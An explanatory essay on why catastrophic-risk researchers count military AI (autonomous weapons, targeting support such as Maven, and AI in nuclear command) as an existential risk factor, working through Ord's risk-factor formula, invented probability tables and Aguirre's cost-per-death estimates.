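# Why catastrophic-risk researchers count military AI among existential risk factors

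## Military AI and the researchers who study global catastrophe

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence to targeting and weapons. Public debate about it mostly concerns "killer robots", machines that select and attack people on their own. The main questions are legal and ethical: whether such a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, and who is responsible for its mistakes. A smaller group of researchers studies military AI as part of their work on global catastrophic risks, which are risks of grave loss of life across much of the world. The worst of these would cause existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's future potential. These researchers care about military AI mainly because it may affect the chances of other disasters, above all nuclear war and the loss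 of control over advanced AI.

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) point out in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* that armed forces use a broad family of AI techniques for jobs as different as predictive maintenance, intelligence analysis, cyber defence and missile defence, and that no single use is representative. One of their examples is DART, a program the US military used to plan and schedule logistics in the first Gulf War. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed that DART alone had paid back thirty years of investment in AI. The three researchers expected the next few years to look "relatively mundane". But military spending on AI was already rising. Harvard's Belfer Center gives an estimate of $9.2 billion worldwide in 2023, double the figure for the year before, and by 2026 armed forces in at least two wars were using AI for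 much more than logistics.

### Weapons, advice and nuclear command

The three military uses of AI that matter most for catastrophic risk are autonomous weapons, software that advises commanders, and AI in the systems that warn of nuclear attack and control nuclear forces. People often fail to distinguish between them.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify if a person picks the target, even if its software is sophisticated. An autonomous weapon also need not use AI in the modern sense. Dozens of countries have for years protected their warships with automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that found 49 weapon systems in service that could engage targets without an operator. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard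 AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a narrower class, lethal autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, and most of the recent concern is about these.

One of them, a small Russian drone, killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when it hit a wall and exploded on its way to a petrol station. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) draws on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. According to these sources, operators programmed the drone to fly towards the station, and once close, it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise. It carried a small commercial Nvidia computer and had no antenna for a pilot to steer it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic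 and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians. The case also shows that the definition can be hard to apply, since people chose the station and the drone chose the exact target. In the earlier AI drones that both armies fly, a remote pilot selects the target and software takes over only for the final approach.

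A decision-support system is software that advises a human, for example by proposing targets or assessing threats. The best-known is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes for the US military. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons for them in the air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. The system has over 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

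Maven is not an autonomous weapon. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* records that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, insisted in March that humans always make the final decision to strike. But a thousand targets in a day is roughly one every minute and a half. Judging how meaningful the human decision was would require knowing how long each officer spent on each target, which can't be worked out from that average because many officers share the work.

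The last of the three uses is in nuclear command and control, which comprises the people, sensors, communications and procedures that detect attacks, order nuclear strikes and prevent unauthorised ones. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, considers the integration of AI here the gravest risk in the whole area. This use is also the hardest to illustrate because states guard the details closely, so the example here is a statement of intent. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions itself. The following month the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, publicly resolved to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. In Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, Matt Lerner counts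 this among the few good signs of recent years. However, the commitment covers only the launch decision and leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and assessments on which a president would act.

An argument about one of these uses may not apply to another. A treaty banning autonomous weapons would not cover Maven or an early-warning system that misread a radar signal. A promise to keep a human in charge of nuclear launch would not restrict drones. The uses can also overlap, as when a decision-support system advises an officer in a nuclear command post.

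### Who the researchers are

The field is small and its institutions share founders. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote its best-known general survey, *The Precipice* (2020). The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Rees also co-edited the book that includes the chapter by Maas and colleagues. Tallinn, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and others later founded the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on how to use the money they have promised to charity, and its researchers study military AI to find where a grant would reduce the most risk.

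Researchers do not all mean the same thing by a global catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for risks that affect about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people today. Maas and colleagues set the threshold at a million deaths across several regions, within minutes to several years. Their figure falls within the range left open by an early definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who said that 10,000 deaths might not amount to a global catastrophe but 10 million would. One can easily imagine weapons, unlike asteroids, killing hundreds of thousands or a few million people and no more, so researchers have to decide whether such events count.

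Many people in these organisations are longtermists, who hold that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. If humanity survives, the people still to be born may vastly outnumber everyone now alive. If their lives matter as much as ours, an event that prevents them from ever living is far worse than one that kills a great many people but leaves survivors to rebuild. A small cut in the probability of extinction can then be worth more than a large and certain benefit to the present generation. Longtermists therefore first ask of any weapon how likely it is to set off a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, a habit that may look cold to outsiders.

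Some who study catastrophic risk do not share this outlook. Luke Kemp, while at the Cambridge centre, argued with Carla Zoe Cremer in 2021 that a field concerned with everyone's survival relied too heavily on a few contested moral views, including strong longtermism. Garcia, a professor of international relations, bases the case on escalation, international law and human accountability, none of which requires assumptions about people who do not yet exist. Founders Pledge appeals to both audiences. Its researcher Christian Ruhl wrote in *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* that autonomy in weapons affects both the long-term future of the world and "the lives of billions ...". A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a disaster on nearly any moral view, so longtermism affects how much weight to give the worst outcomes more than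 whether to worry at all.

### How the subject entered the field

The study of global catastrophe grew out of fear of nuclear war. Maas and colleagues recall that nuclear weapons prompted decades of research and activism before anyone used the term "existential risk", and that some leading scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, briefly worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. When AI researchers began to speak publicly about autonomous weapons, they compared them to nuclear weapons.

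The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter on AI weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the early signatories. Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn signed, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, both advisers to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015).

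The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argues that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Because these weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, the letter says, every significant military could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", within reach of terrorists, dictators and warlords. It acknowledges that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the army that owns them, but argues that this also makes it easier to go to war. It calls for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Meaningful human control has since become a standard demand, meaning that a person with enough understanding, time and authority should decide on each use of force. The letter does not mention extinction. The harms it lists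 are assassination, repression, the destabilising of nations and the selective killing of ethnic groups, which are also central to the human-rights campaign against these weapons.

The nuclear comparison then became more explicit. In *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the philosopher Peter Asaro connected the letter to the seventieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which fell a week later. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, where they agreed on a list of principles for developing AI. They included the principle that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) introduced this principle by recalling the Cold War, when the two superpowers held more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at their peak.

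*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (Aguirre, 2020) was the first detailed argument on the subject written for people concerned with extinction. Aguirre had the impression that parts of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, doubted that the issue was important. Aguirre argued that governing autonomous weapons would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most kinds of task), since both involve rival states, secrecy and pressure to race. Some cheap anti-personnel weapons could also become weapons of mass destruction, and many kinds of autonomous weapons could make wars, including nuclear ones, more likely to start or escalate. Aguirre deliberately left out software that only helps people find targets, so the argument would not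 have covered Maven.

Two years later, *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl 2022) widened the subject to include early-warning and decision-support systems. Ruhl thought that the large campaigning organisations had concentrated on humanitarian harm and left strategic dangers, such as faster decisions and accidental escalation, short of money and people. Ruhl therefore advised donors to fund confidence-building measures (modest steps short of a treaty, such as hotlines or shared testing rules) and research on the strategic dangers, in preference to a legally binding ban. Founders Pledge and the Future of Life Institute disagree on this point, although they fear many of the same outcomes.

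Maas and colleagues followed in 2023 with a survey of existing scholarship. They wrote that, with only a few exceptions, research on global catastrophic risk had paid "relatively little attention" to how military uses of AI could lead to catastrophe. This is odd for a field that grew out of concern about nuclear weapons. According to the survey, researchers who worried about AI mostly had in mind highly general future systems, which they expected to come from outside the defence sector. Most work on military technology looked for lessons, such as what nuclear arms control could teach the people who would one day have to govern advanced AI. Hardly anyone had examined in detail whether the systems that armies were already buying could contribute to a catastrophe.

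### The puzzle

Few of these researchers expect autonomous weapons to end civilisation by themselves. Maas and colleagues doubt that such weapons could, in the near future, kill even a million people, their threshold for a global catastrophe. Aguirre takes the prospect of mass killing more seriously, but thinks the most worrisome way these weapons could destabilise the world is probably by starting or escalating a war by accident. Yet many in the field rank military AI as a serious concern. Garcia's chapter places it among the main catastrophic risks of 2026, and Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* argues that the safety of these systems should be a major priority for grantmakers. If the weapons are not the expected catastrophe, the concern must be that military AI makes some other catastrophe more likely. The field would call it an existential risk factor, a condition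 that raises the probability of existential catastrophe but need not be the catastrophe itself.

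## What makes something an existential risk factor

Toby Ord precisely defined the idea in *The Precipice*. According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), Ord counts both conditions that make an existential catastrophe more likely and conditions that leave humanity less able to respond to one. The paper uses Ord's example of a war between great powers. Such a war might leave most people alive, but it could push the countries fighting it to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to spend heavily on inventing worse ones.

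Ord took the model from public health. Researchers who measure the world's burden of disease divide it by illness, such as cancer and heart attacks. They also calculate how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked, because smoking, though not itself a disease, makes several diseases more common. Ord wanted to do the same for existential risk. One can divide the total by hazard (asteroids, engineered pandemics, AI that escapes human control), or ask how much it would fall without some condition of the world.

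The size of a factor is therefore a difference between two probabilities. One is the probability of existential catastrophe over some period, usually a century, as things stand. The other is the same probability with the factor at its minimum. Writing X for existential catastrophe and F for the factor:

contribution of F = P(X | F as things stand) − P(X | F at its minimum)

In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord explained the idea of a risk factor by imagining a button that guarantees no great-power war for a hundred years, and asking how much safer we would be if we pressed it. The answer is a probability, so we can compare it directly with the risk from asteroids. Ord thought this would correct a prejudice among people in effective altruism, who tend to see someone working on asteroids as a colleague but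 don't feel the same about someone trying to ease tension between the United States and China, even though asteroids pose far less than a 1% risk over the century.

The contributions of different risk factors do not have to add up to the total risk, because factors overlap. If rivalry between states causes both wars and careless AI development, then ending the rivalry removes some of the risk that ending war would also have removed. Ending war afterwards would therefore reduce risk by less than its listed contribution. This means the contributions on a list of factors could sum to more than the total risk, even if each entry is correct.

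Ord calls the opposite of a risk factor a security factor, and suggests peace between great powers and strong international institutions as examples. It isn't always obvious which is which. A commenter on Aguirre's essay pointed out that political stability sounds like a security factor, but that a stable worldwide tyranny might itself be an existential catastrophe. If autonomous weapons let autocrats stay in power without popular support, the added stability could be among the weapons' worst effects.

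### Hazards, factors and catastrophes

A hazard, in the sense used here, can destroy humanity's future by itself. (Ord calls this an existential risk.) The same event can be both a hazard and a factor. A nuclear war would be a hazard if its smoke cooled the planet so much that everyone starved, and a factor if it left survivors too weak and divided to contain an engineered virus twenty years later. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) doesn't make this distinction and uses a single category, "risk source", for anything that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination". The distinction is worth keeping for military AI because the two claims need different evidence. Showing that drone swarms are a hazard requires evidence that they could kill on an enormous scale, while showing that they are a factor requires evidence that they change the odds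 of another catastrophe. Maas and colleagues considered both possibilities when they asked whether military AI could "constitute or contribute to" a global catastrophe.

Global catastrophic risk is another separate category, defined by the scale of an outcome. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe even by the strictest threshold mentioned earlier, a tenth of the world's population, whether or not it made anything else more likely. An existential risk factor, by contrast, need not kill anyone. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on the book, quotes Ord's examples of economic stagnation and a breakdown of the international order, and his remark that the mere threat of such things could be a factor if it caused enough discord or panic. Garcia lists AI in military decision-making among the global catastrophic risks, but whether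 it is also an existential risk factor depends on how often the catastrophes it might lead to would be beyond recovery.

*The precipice* (2020) distinguishes three ways humanity could lose its future: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a civilisation that survives but is locked into a terrible form. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a similar list that includes permanent human disempowerment, and treats these as separate outcomes rather than degrees of damage. They cannot be ranked by death toll. A war that killed half of humanity would not be existential if the other half rebuilt, while a coup that killed a few thousand could be, if the new rulers had machines to enforce their orders and nobody could ever remove them. The philosopher Hilary Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that researchers do not agree on exactly what makes an event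 existential. Anyone who estimates existential risk therefore has to choose a definition first, and two people's estimates may differ partly because they chose different ones.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wanted to draw attention to AI that already exists, at a time when most writing on AI and extinction assumed systems at least as capable as people. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has since named the two pictures decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, typically a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, each survivable, which weaken institutions until a shock that a healthier world would have withstood causes a collapse. Military AI fits the accumulative picture better. Faster decisions, less testing and worse relations between rivals might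 each do little harm for years, but together they could worsen a later crisis over a border or an island. The accumulative picture is harder to test, though, because a long period without disaster is what we would expect if it were true.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the parts of the argument fit together. Suppose the chance of a great-power war this century is 27% without military AI, and that military AI raises it to 30%. Suppose also that existential catastrophe follows in 3% of futures with such a war and in 1% of futures without one.

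Without military AI, the total risk is 27% of 3% plus 73% of 1%, or 1.54%. With it, the total is 30% of 3% plus 70% of 1%, or 1.60%. By Ord's formula, military AI contributes the difference of 0.06 percentage points, or six more catastrophes in 10,000 possible futures.

The contribution also equals the rise in the chance of war (3 percentage points) multiplied by the extra chance of catastrophe that a war brings (3% minus 1%, or 2 percentage points), so the starting figure of 27% doesn't affect it. If wars made catastrophe no more likely, military AI could double the number of wars without adding to existential risk, however many people those wars killed.

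The shortcut holds only if military AI affects nothing except how often wars break out. It might also make wars more dangerous once they begin, for instance by speeding up exchanges of fire between nuclear powers. Or it might make futures without war more dangerous, if military competition led developers to build advanced AI carelessly. The table shows the effect of small changes like these.

| Invented case | Chance of war | Catastrophe if war | Catastrophe if no war | Total risk | Added by military AI |
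|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No military AI | 27% | 3% | 1% | 1.54% | – |
| War becomes likelier | 30% | 3% | 1% | 1.60% | 0.06 points |
| War becomes likelier and more dangerous | 30% | 3.5% | 1% | 1.75% | 0.21 points |
| War becomes likelier and peace more dangerous | 30% | 3% | 1.1% | 1.67% | 0.13 points |

Raising the risk of catastrophe during wartime by half a percentage point adds 0.15 points to the total risk, more than twice as much as the three-point rise in the chance of war. The extra wars occur in only 3 futures out of 100, whereas a change in how wars go affects all 30 futures that contain one. Raising the peacetime risk by a tenth of a point adds 0.07 points, also more than the extra wars do, because 70 futures in 100 are peaceful. The argument that military AI makes war more likely gets most of the attention, but in this example that effect is the smallest of the three, and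 the added danger during wartime is the largest. With other invented numbers, the order could change. But anyone who argues that military AI is an existential risk factor needs a view on all three effects, and evidence is hardest to find for those on wartime and peacetime danger.

### What researchers have estimated

Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. Ord guesses that about a tenth of this risk would disappear if great-power war were impossible, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of one in six is one in sixty, or about 1.7 percentage points. Ord gives unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) a one-in-ten chance of causing such a catastrophe, engineered pandemics one in thirty, climate change one in a thousand, and all natural hazards together about one in ten thousand. By these estimates,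 great-power war would add more risk than all but the largest hazards.

These figures are the considered guesses of one philosopher, Toby Ord. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they should convey the right order of magnitude and no more. In *The Precipice*, Ord explains that he gives them anyway because vague language protects an author from correction, and he would "love to be pinned down".

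*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022), which Stephen Clare published under a pseudonym, is the most detailed attempt to break the figure for war into parts. Clare read several book-length reviews of the literature on war, spoke to about twenty experts, and estimated a 35% chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100, a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War, and a 0.1% to 1% chance of a war that kills everyone. He then modelled several routes from war to existential catastrophe, assigning a probability to each step.

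More than 99% of the risk in the model comes from the use of weapons that do not exist yet. Clare thought it more likely than not that someone would invent a weapon at least as transformative as the nuclear bomb. Clare put the chance that a state would then use it at 5 to 30% if the great powers stayed at peace and 30 to 70% if they fought, and the chance that its use would be an existential catastrophe at 0.1 to 15% in peacetime and 0.5 to 25% in war. The other routes contribute far less. For example, if a great-power war took place, Clare estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that the victor would impose a permanent worldwide tyranny. Altogether, the model yields a 1 to 2% chance of existential disaster from great-power war before 2100.

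This agrees well with Ord's 1.7 points, as Clare noted. But the agreement doesn't confirm the estimate, because Clare knew Ord's figure and the inputs are loose enough to produce almost any total. Several of the academics whom Clare consulted "kind of hated" the model. They objected that it had no feedback loops (new weapons can raise tension, which speeds up the search for newer weapons) and that it omitted rogue states and regional wars that draw in larger powers. Clare also left out the effects tension can have without leading to war, such as blocking treaties on pandemics or AI, because they seemed too uncertain even to guess at. This omission is serious for military AI, because much of the argument about racing concerns rivals that never fight.

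In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of AI safety and governance researchers. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide probability among several explanations of how it happened, including war made worse by AI. Respondents disagreed considerably, and no explanation received most of the probability. To convert their answers into a contribution in Ord's sense, one would also need to know how likely they thought such a catastrophe was, and how likely the same wars would have been without AI.

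Ord and Clare estimated the effect of war, while military AI would contribute indirectly, by making war more likely. Founders Pledge writes that military AI could "increase the risk factors" for other problems, including great-power war. The formula still allows a rough estimate of this contribution. If military AI raised the chance of a great-power war by a tenth of its present value and changed nothing else, it would add a tenth of the risk that war contributes. On Ord's figures, that is about 0.17 percentage points, or one in six hundred, which is small but would exceed his figure for climate change. The result depends on the assumed increase of a tenth, and none of these estimates can be used to check that assumption.

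### Could a nuclear war be existential at all?

Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over the century, as the review of his book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes. This is surprisingly low compared with the one in sixty for great-power war. It implies that most of the danger Ord sees in great-power war comes through something other than nuclear arsenals, as in Clare's model. Yet nuclear war is the disaster that people who worry about military AI mention first.

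The estimates are low because killing everyone is very difficult. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, 3% of the world's population, yet the loss is not visible on a graph of world population. A war would have to be about thirty times as severe to cause extinction. Blast and radiation would not reach everyone, so the case for extinction rests mainly on nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail around the world. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher whose work Clare drew on, put the chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter at about 11%. Rodriguez took the climate research behind this estimate at face value, but that research is controversial, and Clare preferred 5%.

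Even a severe nuclear winter need not be existential. Rodriguez considered a catastrophe that left one person in ten thousand alive, about 800,000 people. If these survivors lived in 80 separate groups, each with a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out is 0.9^80, or roughly 1 in 4,600. This calculation assumes that each group's survival is independent of the others'. A decade of cold and darkness would strike all the groups at once, making it more likely that they all die out.

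Humanity could also survive a catastrophe but never recover. In the interview with Ord, during a discussion of extreme warming, Wiblin suggested that a much smaller population might never again support enough specialists and factories to make things like microprocessors, and so would stop developing. Ord was doubtful, since the world once had only a billion people and kept developing, and survivors would understand much of our technology. But he accepted that the argument must hold if the population is small enough, since ten people, for example, would not rebuild industry.

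Ord's estimate is above zero partly because of what scientists don't know. People feared from 1945 onwards that nuclear weapons could end the world, but scientists found the most plausible mechanism, nuclear winter, only in 1982 and 1983. Ord thinks the earlier fear was reasonable because the weapons were unprecedented and few people had looked for mechanisms. The same reasoning allows for another mechanism that no one has found yet. The argument is fair, but it would support a small probability for nearly any unprecedented event, and it doesn't help determine how small.

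Ord (2024) judged in *The Precipice revisited* that the risk of nuclear war had risen since the original book came out, because of the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. These developments make nuclear war more likely, but they don't make humanity less likely to recover from one. On present estimates, an all-out nuclear war would most probably be the worst event in human history but leave survivors who could recover. Someone who cares only about existential risk will therefore give it less weight than advanced AI or engineered pandemics. Aguirre made the case in terms of the number of deaths, which does not justify giving nuclear war less weight.

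### Aguirre's sum

Defenders of autonomous weapons often argue that they spare soldiers. Aguirre weighs this benefit against a slightly higher chance of nuclear war. In Aguirre's account, estimates of the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades range from about 0.5% to 20%, and such a war would probably kill between 1 and 7 billion people in its first year. If the chance rose by a tenth of its value, from 5% to 5.5% for example, the low estimates would give 500,000 additional expected deaths (a tenth of 0.5% of 1 billion). The high estimates would give about 140 million (a tenth of 20% of 7 billion), which Aguirre rounds up to 150 million. These figures are averages across possible futures, including a few in which nuclear war kills billions and many more in which it kills nobody.

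Aguirre also put the comparison in general terms. Suppose that a war fought by people would kill S soldiers, and that it has a probability p of leading to a nuclear war that kills N people. If machines replace the soldiers, S lives are saved but the probability rises to q. The change costs more lives than it saves whenever

(q − p) × N > S

Aguirre takes S, the number of soldiers saved, to be in the tens of thousands at most. If S is 50,000 and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the two sides balance when q − p, the increase in the probability of nuclear war, is one in 20,000. On these assumptions, even a barely perceptible increase in that probability would outweigh the soldiers saved. The inequality does not depend on longtermism, because it leaves out everyone not yet born.

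A critic who had written longer sceptical posts about the campaign against autonomous weapons replied in the comments. About 87,000 people a year were then dying in conflicts involving states, and if automation cut this by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. The critic agreed that a 10% rise in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh this benefit, but thought 10% was too pessimistic. The critic argued that states go to war over national interests, that more precise weapons do not make them much more willing to fight, and that an incident is less likely to escalate if no one dies in the first exchange. Small clashes could therefore become more likely even as the expected death toll from war as a whole falls.

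The critic also thought the top of Aguirre's range was misleading because it multiplies the most pessimistic values of two guesses. With middle values, a 10% chance of a war that kills 4 billion people, raising that chance by a tenth, to 11%, adds 40 million expected deaths. Aguirre did not see why the average should lie near the bottom of the range. The critic conceded that where it lay made little practical difference, and that the effect on nuclear war mattered much more than some of the direct effects they had been discussing.

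Aguirre replied that no one can easily predict whether small conflicts would multiply enough to cancel out the soldiers' lives saved, but that once large wars are counted, only someone at the optimistic end of the range could expect the lives saved to offset the lives lost. Aguirre agreed with the critic that people have a poor record of predicting what new military technology will do, and concluded that caution was wise.

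At the lowest values in Aguirre's range, the critic is right, since the 650,000 lives saved exceed the 500,000 lost even if the risk of nuclear war rises by the full 10%. At the middle values, a rise of less than a fifth of one percent, from a risk of 10% to about 10.02%, would cancel the whole benefit. Nobody can measure a change that small. The critic therefore has to argue that autonomous weapons leave the risk practically unchanged or reduce it, not just that the 10% rise is too large. The argument about early clashes without casualties, if correct, would establish this. Aguirre chose the 10% rise to illustrate how much harm a modest increase would do, not as a finding. His calculation therefore shows how high the stakes are, but not whether autonomous weapons raise or lower the risk.

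The critic pointed out that autonomous weapons might save lives in a large war too, and that even a nuclear war might not involve major attacks on cities. Aguirre had already addressed the first point in the essay, arguing that a conventional war large enough for the weapons to save millions of lives would be hard to keep from turning nuclear. People who have studied the question closely still disagree. Clare cites a report in which Kyle Bogosian tentatively concludes that the weapons are beneficial because they may reduce harm to people in war. Clare tentatively concludes the opposite, giving more weight to misuse and to the effect on the development of AI.

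### Is almost everything a risk factor?

An obvious objection to the concept is that it excludes too little. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply it to technology companies' wealth, facial-recognition surveillance and the spread of disinformation. Each could plausibly weaken the response to some great danger, but so could bad schools. Ord saw this problem from the start and called the idea "a dangerous observation". People who learn that a cause can reduce existential risk indirectly may use this to justify what they already wanted to do. Money and effort would then move from neglected dangers, such as engineered pandemics, to good causes that millions of people already support.

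Ord's formula helps somewhat, because researchers using it estimate how large a factor is instead of asking only whether something is one. A factor that contributes one part in a million may be real but not worth anyone's time. Ord also pointed out that a factor may be very large but affected by so many things that no one person or grant can shift it noticeably. World peace is the standard example. Work on military AI is fairly promising by comparison, because there are specific things people could do, from setting testing rules to negotiating agreements on nuclear command, and few people are working on them.

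Military AI fits the formula less well in one respect, because the formula assumes that a risk factor has a clear minimum. For great-power war, the minimum is no such war. For military AI, it could mean a world in which armies use no AI at all, even to schedule spare parts. It could also mean a world with Maven but no autonomous weapons, or one with both but no AI near nuclear forces. Armies that gave up AI might go back to tired officers watching radar screens, or to the simpler automatic guns that navies have used for decades, and these have dangers of their own. A claim about how much military AI adds to existential risk therefore has no definite meaning until one says what would replace it. In practice, it is better to estimate the contribution of one use at a time, compared with the system it would replace.

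### Multiplying guesses

The other complaint is that an argument running from military AI to war, from war to the use of some terrible weapon, and from there to the end of civilisation relies on a guess at each step, and errors in the guesses multiply. For Clare's main route, suppose that the chance of someone inventing the new weapon is 50% and that a great-power war breaks out. The lowest values at each later step then give a risk of 0.075%, and the highest give 8.75%, more than a hundred times as much. Clare openly acknowledged this uncertainty, expected further research to change some of the estimates by a factor of ten, and claimed only that the ranking of the routes would hold. Researchers also can't check such guesses against past results, as election forecasters can, because no such catastrophe has ever happened.

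People also tend to find stories with many steps more convincing than they should. Wiblin suspected that people are drawn to accounts in which several things go wrong because each added detail makes the story more vivid, even though it can only make it less probable. Ord made a related point about double catastrophes. If two unconnected disasters each have a one-in-a-hundred chance, the chance of both is one in ten thousand, which is usually too small to matter beside the larger single risks. Ord had tried to construct a case in which such a combination added a lot of risk, found it hard, and invited others to do better. Ord and Koehler agreed that the more promising cases are those in which a factor slightly worsens a risk that is already large. A factor that raised a one-in-ten risk from AI by a tenth would add one percentage point.

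That argument depends largely on the steps being unconnected. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a similar warning about combining the probabilities of its different endpoints, which may well depend on one another. In the case of military AI, the steps are plainly connected. The rivalry that makes a war more likely also gives governments a reason to rush new weapons into service, and, as Clare notes, a military that fears it is losing may use a weapon it has barely tested. Multiplying the chance of war by the chance that such weapons fail in peacetime will therefore give an answer that is too low. A long series of guesses can understate a risk as easily as exaggerate it, and only evidence about the individual steps can correct this.

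## Could autonomous weapons cause a global catastrophe by themselves?

If swarms of small armed drones could kill millions of people, they would be a global hazard in their own right, and the case that military AI threatens the whole world would not depend on a chain of guesses about wars and crises. Some campaigners already call these swarms weapons of mass destruction, and Aguirre defended the label in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*.

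Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one with which a single person's decision can directly kill many people, with very little support from others, such as an army. Guns, tanks and aircraft do not qualify, because the deaths they cause grow roughly in line with the number of people using them. Deaths from a nuclear bomb are not limited in this way, and neither would be deaths from a swarm of drones that found their own targets. Aguirre considered also requiring that such weapons be physically destructive or indiscriminate, but chemical weapons count even though they leave buildings standing, and a germ engineered to attack only people with certain genes would surely count too.

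This definition requires autonomy, so a thousand drones with a thousand pilots are conventional weapons, however many people they kill. It also sets no minimum number of deaths, so Aguirre could be right about the label even if swarms could never kill on the scale of a global catastrophe.

### The $40 million estimate

Aguirre supposed that mass production could lower the price of a small armed drone to about $100. If half the drones failed, each death would take two drones and cost $200. Aguirre doubled this to allow for delivery, which gives $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. For comparison, Aguirre cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people. A nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after a development programme costing billions. By this estimate, a drone swarm would kill about as many people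 per dollar as a nuclear warhead and cost far less to develop.

Maas and colleagues compared Aguirre's figure with published estimates of what nuclear weapons cost. An American B61 bomb costs about $4.9 million, and estimates for a North Korean warhead run from $18 million to $53 million. If one bomb kills 100,000 people, the B61 costs $49 per death and the North Korean warhead $180 to $530, excluding the aircraft or missile that carries it. Maas and colleagues concluded that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically. They added that some states might find swarms easier to obtain, because making them depends less on materials that governments control, such as fissile material.

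Ease of access probably matters more than the price per death. A state with nuclear weapons has little reason to buy a second means of destroying cities, but a state without them would compare $40 million for autonomous weapons with the billions a nuclear programme costs.

### The test of a million deaths

At Aguirre's rates, reaching the threshold of a million deaths would take two million drones and $400 million. Maas and colleagues quote the drone specialist Zachary Kallenborn, who thinks a swarm could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but less than most other major nuclear weapons. The Hiroshima bomb killed at least 140,000 people, so reaching a million would take about seven attacks of that size in different parts of the world.

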